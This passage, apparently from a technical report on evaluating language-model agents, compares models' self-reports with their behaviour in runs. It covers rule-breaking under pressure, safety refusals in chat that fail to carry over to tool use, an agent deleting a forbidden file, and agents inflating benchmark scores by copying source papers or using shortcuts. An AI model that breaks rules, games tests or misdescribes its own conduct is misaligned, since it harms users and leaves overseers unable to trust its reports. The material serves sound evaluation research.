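The researchers defined 23 such habits, each with a short list of possible behaviours. They then ran 18 models as agents on 86 everyday tasks, three times each, with a web search tool, a tool for running code and a simulated user that could answer questions and ask for changes. A language model labelled the behaviour in each run without being told which model had produced it. When at least two of three human annotators agreed on a label, its label matched theirs in 84% of cases.

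For 14 of the models, the researchers also turned each habit into a multiple-choice question. They told the models to report what they usually do, not what an ideal assistant would do, and asked each question ten times with the options in different orders. The table shows the most common answer for eight of the habits and how often the agents behaved that way in the runs where the habit applied.

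| Habit | Most popular answer | Share of answers | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the user questions | Both before and after the first result | 91.4% | 15.9% |
| Responding when the user finds a problem | Admits the mistake | 96.4% | 22.9% |
| Expressing certainty | Gives a conclusion with its limits | 100.0% | 31.3% |
| Handling requirements that conflict | Explains the conflict and offers an alternative | 100.0% | 42.8% |
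| Keeping earlier requirements in later versions | Does so inconsistently | 67.9% | 27.4% |
| Checking the first result | Shows no check | 75.7% | 59.6% |
| Explaining a recommendation | Explains thoroughly | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| Using the user's details | Tailors the answer to them | 100.0% | 95.9% |

Part of the gap between 91.4% and 15.9% arises because the question asks about a model's usual behaviour, which it may not show in every run. Suppose an agent asks questions in both phases in 40% of runs and does each of three other things in 20%. "Both phases" is then the correct answer, and a model that predicts its own behaviour accurately will choose it every time. But this can't explain the whole gap. With four possible behaviours, the most common one must account for at least 25% of a model's runs, so an average of 15.9% means that "both phases" can be the usual behaviour of at most eight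 of the 14 models.

Several of the wrong answers make the models look better than they are. Admitting mistakes was the most common self-description for each of the 14 models (tied with another answer for one model), but it was the most common behaviour for only one. Other wrong answers make the models look worse. The models often reported that they show no check of their first result, and they said they lose track of earlier requirements more often than they actually did. Song and colleagues therefore don't conclude that models generally describe themselves as better than they are.

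The agents have stable habits, so a lack of them doesn't explain the mismatch either. When the researchers profiled a model on half the tasks and looked for the closest match among profiles from the other half, they found the same model 90% of the time. The questionnaire was poor at identifying these habits.

### Whether a model is describing itself

Across the 23 habits, a model's most frequent answer matched its most common behaviour 50.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% expected by chance. The difference may reflect modest self-knowledge, but a model could also beat chance by knowing how AI assistants usually behave. For example, if nearly every assistant tailors its answers to the user, a model that claims to do so will be right without knowing anything about itself.

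To check this, Song and colleagues compared each model's answers with the behaviour of the other 13 models. If the answers contain information about the model itself, they should match its own behaviour better than the other models' behaviour. On average, the match was only slightly better, at 50.9% for the model itself and 48.7% for the others.

| Model | Match with its own behaviour | Average match with the other models | Difference (points) |
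|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.5% | 31.8% | +24.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 69.6% | 51.8% | +17.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.2% | 54.8% | +10.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.2% | 60.9% | +4.3 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 43.5% | 45.2% | −1.7 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 43.5% | 52.5% | −9.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 34.8% | 46.2% | −11.4 |
| Average of all 14 | 50.9% | 48.7% | +2.2 |

Each habit counts for 4.3 points, so many of the differences are small. Claude Opus 5 is the clearest exception. Its answers matched its own behaviour on 13 of the 23 habits, but matched the average other model's behaviour on only about seven. This gap is the largest of 14, so it is probably partly luck, but a gap of almost six habits still suggests that some models' self-reports contain information about the models themselves. A high match with a model's own behaviour is not enough to show this, because GPT-5.6 Sol's answers matched its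 own behaviour better than Opus's did, but they also matched the other models' behaviour.

The self-reports were worse at showing how often a model does something. Song and colleagues measured how closely the frequencies of the answers matched the frequencies of the behaviours, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The models scored 0.479, below the 0.581 that random answers would score. The models tend to give the same answer nearly every time, even though their behaviour varies from task to task. A buyer would therefore learn little by asking an agent how often it will interrupt with questions.

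*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar result on a larger scale, according to Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*. Across 345,000 agent runs by 80 models, the models' behavioural traits correlated only weakly with the traits they reported having.

### A promise that every model makes

Kang and colleagues asked about compliance with company rules, which is closer to the billing example. They tested three open models, GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, on 96 items from 12 regulated fields. Each test had three turns:

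1. The researchers asked the model how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. Another model rated its commitment to the rules from 1 to 5.
2. They described a specific situation and asked the model to choose an action. In most items the description included some pressure to break the rule, such as urgency or a manager's request.
3. They challenged the choice and recorded the model's final decision.

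Every model expressed a strong or absolute commitment in every run, with a rating of at least 4. In the main condition, the final decision still broke the rules in 2.9% of Gemma's runs, 5.5% of DeepSeek's and 6.2% of GLM's.

The models nearly always kept their promise to comply, but the opening question added no information because every model made that promise every time. The gap between promise and behavior is therefore just the violation rate, which a tester could have measured without asking the question. Gemma complied more often than GLM, but their answers did not reflect this. The answers also did not reflect the effect of a prompt that described the agent as careful about compliance and gave it three "memories" of resisting pressure. This prompt raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 percentage points and had no clear effect on the other two models, but all three expressed the same strong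 commitment with or without it.

Kang and colleagues note that a more specific question might have shown differences between the models. Their test also understates the gap between a model's answers and its behavior as an agent, because the models "acted" only by choosing among written options, with the rules in the prompt and no tools.

Small violation rates can add up over a long run. If an agent faced ten such decisions, each with an independent 6.2% risk, it would break at least one rule 47% of the time. With a 2.9% risk, it would do so 25% of the time. In Chen's compaction experiment, agents that could see the rule never broke it, but the scenarios did not end with someone arguing against the rule.

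### How the answer options change the gap

The size of the gap between what a model says and what it chooses also depends on how researchers ask. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 24 models endorse in the abstract (stated preferences) with the values implied by their choices in particular cases (revealed preferences).

The study covered 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and creativity. To measure stated preferences, the researchers asked each model which of two values mattered more, and ranked the values by how often the model chose them. To measure revealed preferences, they gave the model 3,000 dilemmas in which different actions served different values, and ranked the values by the model's choices. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings measures how closely a model's stated values match its choices.

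They then varied the options. In the forced version, the model had to choose one side. In the expanded version, it could also answer that both were equal or that it depends, and the researchers left those answers out of the rankings.

- With forced choices on both sides, the correlation varied widely. For Llama 3.1 405B it was about 0.2.
- When models could decline to choose between abstract values but still had to choose in the dilemmas, most correlations rose substantially. Llama's rose to about 0.7.
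- When they could decline on both sides, many correlations fell to around zero or below.

The rise probably comes from removing arbitrary answers. A model with no preference between creativity and adaptability still has to pick one in a forced comparison, and that pick counts as much in the ranking as one based on a firm preference about truthfulness. With the extra options, only the clearer preferences remain. These predicted the model's choices fairly well, which is the strongest evidence here for asking models about their values. Among the 16 models with a published capability score, the more capable ones tended to have higher correlations in this version (a rank correlation of 0.58). The linear correlation was weaker and not statistically significant.

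The correlation in the last result was near zero because many models answered most of the dilemmas with "depends" or "equal", which left few clear choices and made the rankings unstable. The low correlation therefore doesn't show that the models contradict themselves, but it does suggest that many of their choices in the forced version were not firm. An agent often can't answer "it depends". It has to edit the billing module or leave it alone, and its choice may depend on details that no list of values mentions.

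Both sides of this comparison are written answers, so even a correlation of 0.7 doesn't show that stated values predict what an agent does with tools. The comparison also shows that a single figure for "the gap" means little unless the answer options are reported with it.

### Putting a model's words into its instructions

If a model's stated values are sensible, a developer might add them to its instructions to make it follow them. Mahajan and colleagues tried this by putting each model's own ranking of the 16 values in the system prompt before the dilemmas. A few models' choices moved closer to their stated values, but many moved further away, including those of all the Claude models.

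Instructions about specific habits also had uneven effects in the study by Song and colleagues, who told two Gemma models to adopt behaviours they rarely showed. When told to ask the user questions both before and after the first result, Gemma 4 31B did so in 53% of cases, up from 6%. An instruction to cite sources throughout raised that behaviour only from 4% to 7%, while an instruction to use emoji throughout almost always worked. So a model can fail to follow a clear description of how to behave, even when the description comes from its developer rather than a questionnaire.

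### Knowing the way is blocked and going there anyway

In the comparisons so far, the question and the action came with different prompts, so a change in the input could explain the gap. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the situation the same for both. Its agent, built on gpt-oss-20b, had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small maze drawn in text. At every step it saw the whole maze and whether it had the key, but no history, so it had nothing to remember. It then reasoned before moving left, right, up or down.

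The researchers sometimes asked the model separate questions about the maze, such as whether there was a wall to its left. In three cases they describe, the model correctly answered that a direction was blocked, although it had chosen to move that way. These cases are illustrations, so they don't show how often this happens.

A broader test tracked the model's preferred move as it reasoned. The researchers stopped the reasoning at many points, and each time made the model choose a move and asked it six factual questions about its current state. The preferred move changed 682 times between these points, but at least one answer switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those changes. In 161 cases the model switched from a good move to a bad one, and in 66 of these all six answers stayed correct. The model's answers to these questions were therefore a poor guide to when its preferred move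 would change.

Adding the answers to a statistical model still improved its predictions of when the agent was about to abandon a good move, raising a standard accuracy score from 0.273 to 0.334.

Okcu and colleagues also calculated a belief–action gap. They trained classifiers to read the agent's position and the state of the key and door from its internal activity, and estimated from its moves how much it valued each possible next state. The gap is

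R = max E[V(a′)] − E[V(a)],

where a is the move the agent made, a′ ranges over all four moves, V is the estimated value of the resulting state, and E is the average over the places where the agent might believe it is. Suppose it is 80% likely to believe it is in cell A and 20% likely to believe it is in cell B. Moving left is worth 5 from A and 1 from B, for an average of 4.2. Moving up is worth 2 from A and 4 from B, for an average of 2.4. If it moves up, the gap is 1.8.

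The average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move without reasoning and 0.268 after it had reasoned. But the classifiers located the agent less accurately after it had reasoned, so the smaller gap does not seem to come from a clearer picture of the maze. Both figures depend on a rough estimate of what the agent values, which predicted only 29% of its moves before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers also fitted the values separately for the two conditions, which makes the gaps harder to compare.

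"Belief" here means what the model believes about a maze's layout, so the study doesn't test whether the model can predict its own actions. But it does show why a short question, which contains none of the reasoning an agent builds up during a run, can miss what drives an action. Inserting reasoning from a different decision into the prompt usually led the model to choose the move which that reasoning favoured, even though the maze was unchanged.

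### From refusing in chat to refusing with tools

Safety testers also send models harmful requests and count the refusals. This measures behaviour directly, because the model doesn't have to predict what it would do. Testers assume that a model that refuses a request in conversation will also refuse to carry it out with tools.

Experiments suggest that a model's safe behavior in chat often doesn't carry over to its actions as an agent. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite Andriushchenko and colleagues, who created the AgentHarm benchmark and found that models that usually refused harmful requests in chat often carried them out when acting as agents, even without a special prompt to get around their safety training. Kumar and colleagues found the same with agents that operate a web browser. Kang and colleagues cite a study by Cartagena and Teixeira of six leading models in six fields, which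 also concluded that safety in text does not transfer to tool calls.

Refusal rates alone don't show how often a model that refuses a request in chat would also refuse it as an agent. Suppose a model refuses 70 of 100 harmful requests in chat and 40 of the same 100 when it has tools. It could have refused as few as 10 or as many as 40 requests in both settings, which is 14% to 57% of its chat refusals. At the low end, the model would be less likely to refuse a request with tools if it had refused that request in chat. To find the actual overlap, a tester must record both outcomes for each request.

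Safety training may contribute to the problem. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's responses and the training rewards the kind they prefer. According to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, most such training uses short prompts and text replies, much like a questionnaire. They cite a direct test in which MacDiarmid and colleagues gave standard training of this kind to a model that behaved badly. Afterwards the model behaved well in chat tests but still misbehaved in agent tasks.

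The chat scores correctly showed that the model had improved in chat, but anyone using them to track the agent's progress would have thought the problem was solved. The result also means that chat scores might predict agent behaviour reasonably well across a set of models, then stop doing so once developers train on chat examples alone.

Training models as agents may not fully remedy the difference between chat and agent behaviour. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young point out that customers can put a model into scaffolds its developer has never seen, and good conduct in the developer's scaffold may not carry over to those. They also concede that nobody knows how large the difference usually is, or how it changes with more training.

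### When a questionnaire is informative

A questionnaire is most useful when the model's job resembles the test. If a company uses a model only to answer customers' written questions, the model's replies are the behaviour that matters, and it doesn't run in a scaffold with tools that the test leaves out. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that a well-designed questionnaire can be valid for narrow risks in chat if its scenarios represent the situations customers will bring.

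A short question test can also check whether a model understands a rule. If the model can't tell that a one-line fix in the billing folder counts as editing the billing module, an agent built on it is likely to make the same mistake. A correct answer rules out that cause of failure, but it doesn't show that the agent will act on what it understands, as the blocked moves in the maze illustrate.

For tendencies, the answers have to differ between models that behave differently. Bayes' rule makes this precise. After a given answer, the odds that an agent behaves well are

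new odds = old odds × P(answer | behaves well) / P(answer | behaves badly).

In the study by Kang and colleagues, every model gave the committed answer whether or not it later broke the rule. The answer had a probability of 1 in both cases, so it didn't change the odds that a model would break the rule.

An unsafe answer can be much more informative than a safe one. Suppose that 99% of models that behave well as agents give the safe answer to a question, and so do 90% of those that behave badly. A safe answer then multiplies the odds of good behaviour by only 1.1. An unsafe answer comes from 1% of the well-behaved models and 10% of the others, so it multiplies the odds of bad behaviour by 10. With figures like these, a company could reasonably use a questionnaire to reject a model or investigate it further, but not to approve one.

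The published results also suggest better ways to ask. Allowing "it depends" as an answer separates firm preferences from arbitrary choices, and repeating a question in different words shows whether the answer is stable. Comparing a model's answers with the behaviour of other models, as Song and colleagues did, shows whether the answers describe that model or assistants in general. These methods make the answers easier to interpret, but checking whether the answers are true requires observing the agent.

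## Designing a test that links the question to the run

A tester can pose the same decision several times, starting with a short question and ending with a live run, and change as little as possible each time. This helps identify which difference between the question and the run explains a gap in the results.

### Five versions of one decision

Suppose a tester prepares 20 jobs like the web shop's date migration. Each has its own code and its own forbidden folder, which the user names in the first message, and in each the agent traces a failed test to a bug in that folder at step 180. The tester runs the agent once on each job, in its usual scaffold, and saves the run when the agent finds the bug. The saved runs supply the material for the first four versions:

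1. Short question. The prompt contains the user's first message, the failed test, the faulty lines of code and a closing question: do you (a) fix the bug or (b) leave it and report it? The closing question doesn't repeat the rule.
2. Full history. The prompt is the same, but the 180 steps of the saved run now come between the first message and the failed test.
3. Compacted history. A summary written by the scaffold's usual summariser replaces the first message and the history. The ending stays the same.
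4. Rule in notes. The tester deletes any mention of the rule from the summary and puts the rule in a notes file, which the model can search before it answers. (In version 3 the model has the same search tool, but its notes don't contain the rule.)
5. Live run. The agent does the whole job from the first message, and nobody asks it a question. The scaffold compacts the history and keeps the rule in the notes file.

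Each version has 200 trials, ten per job. Answering (a) counts as a violation in the first four versions, and changing a file in the forbidden folder counts as one in the live run. The results below are invented.

| Version | Violations | Rate | Change from previous version (points) | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short question | 2 | 1% | – | – |
| Full history | 8 | 4% | +3 | ±3 |
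| Compacted history | 30 | 15% | +11 | ±6 |
| Rule in notes | 34 | 17% | +2 | ±7 |
| Live run | 44 | 22% | +5 | ±8 |

The 3-point rise measures the effect of a long history when the rule is still in the model's context. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was told not to modify sensitive system files but later ran a script that deleted one, although the instruction was still in its context. A history adds both length and the model's own mistakes, so the tester would need another version with neutral filler of the same length to separate their effects.

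The 11-point rise measures the effect of compaction. To find out why it happens, the tester records whether each summary kept the rule. Suppose 140 summaries kept the rule, and the model broke it in 6 of those trials (4%). The other 60 lost the rule, and the model broke it in 24 of those (40%). Nearly all of the rise would then come from trials where the summary lost the rule. The tester could test that explanation directly by putting the rule back into those 60 summaries, a method Chen used in *Governance Decay*.

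Only 2 points separate the two ways of preserving a rule, a summary and notes, but their failures have different causes. A summary can lose the rule, whereas the notes always contain it but the model may not search them. The tester therefore needs a log of the searches.

The last step is the hardest to interpret. In a live run, the agent has to notice the decision for itself, it acts instead of choosing a letter, and it reaches the bug by a different route each time. The tester can separate some of these differences by adding a version that restarts the saved run with working tools and no question. Some live runs may never reach the bug. If 200 of 260 live runs reach it, a rate of 22% among those 200 is 17% among all 260.

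*AgentRewind* (2026) compared two versions of an agent under matched conditions of this kind. Both started from copies of the same failed state and received the same record of the failure. Only one could return to an earlier point in the run, and its instructions said so. Any consistent difference in their results therefore comes from having that option and being told about it.

### How certain the differences are

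For two versions with n independent trials each and violation rates p₁ and p₂, the standard error of the difference is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n).

For the compaction step, the standard error of the difference is √(0.04 × 0.96/200 + 0.15 × 0.85/200), or 0.029. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 6 percentage points, so the true effect is probably between 5 and 17 points. The effects of the other three steps could be close to zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 17% to 22%, the tester would need about 980 independent trials of each version.

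But ten trials of the same job are not independent. If one job has an especially tempting bug, the agent may break the rule in most of its trials, and those trials are mainly evidence about that bug. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shows how strong this effect can be. The agent in that study attempted each of 150 SWE-bench Verified tasks eight times and succeeded in 68% of runs. If every run had an independent 68% chance of success, the agent would be expected to succeed every time on about seven tasks and fail every time on none. It actually succeeded every time on 77 tasks and failed every time on 28.

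Statisticians account for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials per job and ρ is the correlation between trials of the same job. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so 200 trials provide as much information as about 36 independent ones. The margin on the compaction step would grow from 6 points to 13, and the 11-point rise could be due to chance. By a rough calculation, the results of Shen and colleagues imply a ρ of about 0.7 for success, so 0.5 is not extreme, though violations may cluster less.

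Using the same jobs in every version recovers some of this precision. The tester calculates the change for each job and then averages the 20 changes. A job with a tempting bug raises both rates, so it affects the difference less. If the 20 changes had a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error would be about 9 points. Adding jobs would reduce the margin more than adding trials per job.

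*RippleCP* (2026) uses such pairs to measure whether saving a checkpoint helps a coding agent recover from a later failure. The difference within a single pair can change sign when the researchers rerun the pair, so they keep every result and estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole tasks. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends a variance-component analysis, which can also show whether a difference between agents is general or appears only on particular tasks.

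### Restarting from a saved midpoint

Testing late steps from saved runs takes fewer model calls because the tester doesn't have to repeat the early steps. If a live run takes 200 steps with one model call each, 200 live runs take 40,000 calls. Producing the 20 saved runs, each saved at step 180, takes 3,600 calls. Continuing each of them ten times for 20 steps takes another 4,000, for a total of 7,600. The cost in money falls by less, because every late call sends the model a long history.

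To restart a run, the tester has to restore both the text the agent saw and the state of its environment. Shen and colleagues do this as follows:

1. They start a fresh copy of the environment and rerun the recorded commands in order.
2. After every command, they compare the output and the changed files with the record, ignoring harmless differences such as timestamps. If anything else differs, they discard the run.
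3. They save the environment at regular intervals.
4. They give the agent the recorded messages and the remaining step budget, and let it continue with a new random seed.
5. They run the task's own tests on the result.

The share of successful continuations estimates

V(hₜ) = P(success | hₜ, agent, remaining steps),

where hₜ is the history up to step t. By estimating V at many points, the researchers can see where a failed run lost its chance of success. In one run, the chance fell from 9 in 32 to 0 in 32 when a file search at step 6 led the agent to the wrong part of the code. Across 47 failed runs, the largest drop typically came a little over a quarter of the way through. A test that starts at step 180 would miss such an early cause. In the billing example, it could not show whether a plan made at step 30 had already committed the agent to changing the billing code.

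Restoration often fails. Shen and colleagues could reconstruct only 70 of 94 runs, and runs with unpredictable output may differ from the rest in other ways. In graphical interfaces, timing differences can put replayed clicks out of step with the original run, so *Lost in Recovery* (2026) excludes cases where replay fails. *RippleCP* restores saved files and the transcript in about ten seconds on average, but it does not restore programs that were running at the time.

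*SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of error recovery, restarts agents just after a mistake. A simulated user writes new replies in each continuation, because the original replies might not fit what the agent now says. Sometimes the software that serves a model rejects the restored history before the model can act. The benchmark counts these rejections as failures to recover but also reports them separately, because they are not evidence of how the model behaves.

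Results are harder to interpret when a model continues from another model's history. Guo and colleagues let three models continue from the same saved points, which is a fair way to compare how they act from there but doesn't show how often each would have reached those points. Suppose the model that produced the saved runs always rereads the project guidelines before it edits a file. Its histories then repeat the billing rule shortly before the bug appears, and a second model that never rereads guidelines will look more careful than it is. The second model also starts with mistakes it might not have made, and without the ones it would have made itself. Its private reasoning from the earlier steps is missing because it never did that reasoning.

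The value V depends on the agent for the same reason, so one agent may still recover from a point where another has lost its chance. To estimate how often a model breaks a rule in its own work, the tester needs histories from that model in the intended scaffold, and new ones after changing the model.

### Changing only the length

The five versions show what happens at step 180, but not whether the result would be the same at step 40 or 400. Wang and colleagues tried to vary task length systematically in a study published in April 2026. They define a task's intrinsic horizon as the smallest number of actions an ideal agent would need to complete it. Finding and buying headphones under $200 has an intrinsic horizon of eight, however many actions an actual agent takes. This definition distinguishes a long task from a short one done inefficiently.

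The researchers lengthened tasks in two ways. Depth extension adds necessary steps, such as a permission check before a file operation. Breadth extension joins several tasks into one, so the agent has to track more than one goal. They collected more than 3,100 runs with GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots.

On the three kinds of software task, success held up or declined slowly as the tasks got longer, then dropped sharply. The drop came very early on website tasks and later on operating-system and database tasks. Success on robot tasks declined steeply from the start. Beyond the drop on software tasks, the models' scores were low and close together, so a test at that length would be little help in telling which model was better.

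The study doesn't isolate length completely. Each level includes the tasks from the level below plus some longer ones, which may be harder for other reasons. A joined task also requires more correct answers. In the billing test, the tester could insert the same harmless subtasks before the bug in every job and compare violations after 40, 180 and 400 steps. Repeated runs at each length would also help with the hazard estimates that Zhao could not settle from tasks of different lengths.

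### When every attempt has to succeed

Two measures show whether an agent can repeat its successes, which an average success rate doesn't show. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. The table compares two imaginary agents.

| | Always succeeds on 60% of tasks, never on the rest | Has a 60% chance on every task |
|---|---|---|
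| Average success | 60% | 60% |
| At least one of five attempts succeeds | 60% | 99% |
| All five attempts succeed | 60% | 8% |

The agent in the first column suits a company that can find out which tasks the agent handles, while the one in the second column suits a company that can check several results and keep the best.

If c of n runs of a task succeed, an unbiased estimate of pass^k is C(c, k)/C(n, k), the fraction of k-run groups in which every run succeeded. With eight successes in ten runs, the estimate for five attempts is 56/252, or 22%. Raising 0.8 to the fifth power gives 33%, but this method overestimates pass^k on average. The tester should calculate the estimate for each task and then average the results, because using the overall success rate would treat every task as equally difficult.

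The same reasoning applies to conduct. With a 22% violation rate, an agent would keep the rule in all five attempts at a job 29% of the time if every attempt carried the same independent risk. If it always broke the rule on some jobs and never on the others, it would keep the rule in all five attempts on 78% of jobs.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured repeatability in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times, using 165 GAIA tasks and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. (They left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them.) Their twelve measures cover consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability and safety. Outcome consistency is the average over tasks of

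(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of successful runs. It is 1 if all runs of a task end the same way and 0 if half succeed. Four successes in five give 0.36. Five runs make an agent look more consistent than it is. The agent with a 60% chance on every task has a true value of 0.04, but would score about 0.23 on average.

Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, although the newer models solved many more tasks. Agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied their order. Most coped well when the researchers injected tool faults at a rate of 20%. Some were much more sensitive to five rewordings of the task with the same meaning, which is a reason to reword the closing question in the billing test too.

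Rabanser and colleagues used one scaffold for each benchmark and set the models' randomness to zero where they could, so agents with ordinary settings may be less consistent. They left safety out of the overall reliability score because an average could hide a rare but serious violation.

### Grading a long run

The simplest way to grade a run is to check its final state. In the billing example, a program runs the tests for the date migration and compares the billing folder with the original. This takes little effort, and the results are hard to dispute. But it would miss an edit the agent made and later undid, so the program should also check the folder after every action. With pass-or-fail grading, an agent that nearly finished the migration also gets the same grade as one that never started.

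Partial credit separates the two. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, divide each of 46 command-line tasks into subtasks, which include reproducing experiments and repairing scientific software. A program gives each subtask a score rₖ between 0 and 1, and the score for the task is the weighted average

R = Σwₖrₖ / Σwₖ.

The researchers ran 17 models with a limit of 90 minutes per task and counted a task as solved if R was at least 0.95. Grok 4.5 solved 13 tasks (28.3%), while GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 solved seven each (15.2%). Across all models, 6.4% of runs reached 0.95 and 30.8% scored below 0.05. The remaining 62.8% made some progress that a pass-or-fail grade would not have shown. Kimi K2.6, for example, solved no tasks but had five runs that scored between 0.75 and 0.95.

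Time limits affect these scores. Of the unsolved runs, 79% were still going when the 90 minutes ran out. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the limit to three hours, expanded the set to 77 tasks and graded the work every 30 minutes. GPT-6 Astra solved 37 tasks (48.1%), the most of 15 models. On 30 new tasks, the average score was 0.22 with pass-or-fail grading and 0.65 with partial credit. In 65 runs, the final score was more than 0.05 below an earlier interim score, often because the agent had damaged its own work. With a one-hour limit, the model Hunyuan hy4 would have ranked ninth instead of fourth.

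Partial credit is unsuitable for scoring a standing constraint. If the billing rule were one of 20 equally weighted subtasks, an agent that did everything else and broke the rule would score 0.95 and pass. A violation should be scored separately, however well the agent does the rest of the job.

A model judge can grade what a program can't easily check, such as whether the agent told the user about the bug clearly enough. Its accuracy depends on the question. Wang and colleagues used a judge to sort failures into seven types and compared it with one human annotator on 40 runs. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

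κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The judge and the annotator reached 0.84. Two human annotators reached only 0.61 with each other, so the types themselves leave room for disagreement, and a second annotator might have agreed less with the judge.

Finding the step where a run went wrong is harder. Shen and colleagues had four models act as judges and mark the first mistake in failed runs, then restarted the agent just before and just after the marked steps. For 66% of the marks, the agent's chance of success did not fall at that step. Two of the judges also marked a mistake in eight of ten successful runs. A judge's explanation of why an agent edited the billing module is therefore a hypothesis to test by restarting the run.

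### Whether a good score requires the ability

Even accurate grading is misleading if an agent can get a good score without doing what the test is about. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, call the relevant property protocol validity: a score supports a claim about an ability only if the test makes that ability necessary for success. They look for three things in a run's records. The test must have exposed a shortcut, the agent must have used it, and the score must have credited the result. An agent that reads a hidden answer file but doesn't use it has not inflated its score. (A faulty grader can also inflate a score without any action by the agent.)

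The audit covered 2,385 runs on 15 benchmarks. It found inflated scores in 331 of 494 successful runs on Frontier Science (67%), mostly because agents had found and copied the source papers. It also found them in 24 of 36 runs on AutoLab, but found none in five other sets of runs. These figures don't give a general rate of inflated scores, since some sets included only runs that already looked suspicious. The audit also relied on a model judge, which caught 29 of 38 copied answers in a hand-labelled sample and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 genuine ones.

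The researchers measure the inflation by subtracting the score without the shortcut from the score with it. In five cases where they could make this comparison, the difference was between 0.45 and 1.00 on a scale of 0 to 1. In one, a grader gave full marks to an empty submission. In another, an agent had to work out cause and effect from data, but the variables were listed in causal order. Using that order raised its score from 0.018 to 0.639.

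A conduct test can have the same flaw. An agent may never break the billing rule because the folder was read-only, it never reached the bug, or it could tell from the file names what the tester was looking for. None of these is evidence that it follows rules. The tester should confirm that the agent could have made the edit and had a reason to, then run some jobs without the rule. If the agent leaves billing alone in those jobs too, the test does not measure obedience to the rule.

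### What each version costs

The table gives rough numbers of model calls for the billing test, assuming 200 steps per live run.

| Version | Model calls for 200 trials |
|---|---|
| Short question | 200 |
| Full history | 200 |
| Compacted history | 400 (a summary and an answer) |
| Rule in notes | About 400 (a search and an answer) |
| Restart with tools, 20 steps | 4,000 |
| Live run | 40,000 |

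Every version except the live run also relies on the 20 saved runs, which take 3,600 calls in total. A call that asks a question after 150,000 tokens of history costs far more than one that asks it after a few hundred, and so does a call that summarises that history.

In the three-hour benchmark, Li and colleagues estimate an average cost per task of $3.71 for Hunyuan hy4, $67.60 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $397.16 for GPT-6 Astra, at list prices without discounts for repeated text. At those rates, 200 live runs would cost about $740, $13,500 and $79,000. The third hour accounted for about half of the spending but only 21% of the solutions. A shorter time limit would save money but favour fast models.

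The short question is enough to reject a model or to check that it understands the rule. To choose between two summarisers, the tester can summarise the saved runs with each and count the summaries that keep the rule, without rerunning the agent. The compacted version is unnecessary if the scaffold never compacts the context and always keeps the first message.

Restarting runs from midpoints is a good way to compare two prompts or tool settings at a decision the tester already knows about. It can replace most live runs during development, provided the change doesn't affect how the agent reaches that decision. Testers still need live runs to estimate how often the agent meets the decision and breaks the rule in a whole job, and to find decisions they didn't think to include.

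## What such tests can show about deployed agents

Even a well-designed test covers far fewer runs than a popular agent completes in use. Suppose a developer runs its agent on 300 jobs like the web shop's date migration, and the agent never edits a forbidden folder. Customers then start 10,000 runs a day. That result is still compatible with a violation rate of about 1%, or about 100 violations a day.

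### No failures in 300 runs

If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that the test cannot rule out with 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

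| Runs without a failure | Highest rate not ruled out | Failures per day at 10,000 runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

These figures are upper limits, and the true rate could be zero. But bringing the limit down to one failure a day takes 30,000 runs without a failure. Li and colleagues estimated that GPT-6 Astra cost $397 per task on their three-hour benchmark, and at that price the runs would cost about $12 million.

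The limit also assumes that the runs are independent. If the developer ran the agent ten times on each of 30 jobs, and runs of the same job had a correlation of 0.5, the 300 runs would provide about as much information as 55 independent ones. The limit would then be about 5%, or 500 failures a day. If all runs of a job ended the same way, the developer would have only 30 independent results, and the limit would be nearly 10%.

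A change in the kind of work can raise the true rate above the limit. Suppose the agent breaks rules only on jobs that it cannot finish legitimately, and does so on 30% of them. If 1% of the test jobs are like this, the overall rate is 0.3%, and there is a 41% chance of seeing no violations in 300 runs. If 10% of customers' jobs are like this, the rate rises to 3%, or 300 violations a day, even though the agent has not changed.

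Finally, the grader has to notice every failure. If it catches only half of them, the limit for 300 clean runs doubles to 2%.

### What changes when people use an agent

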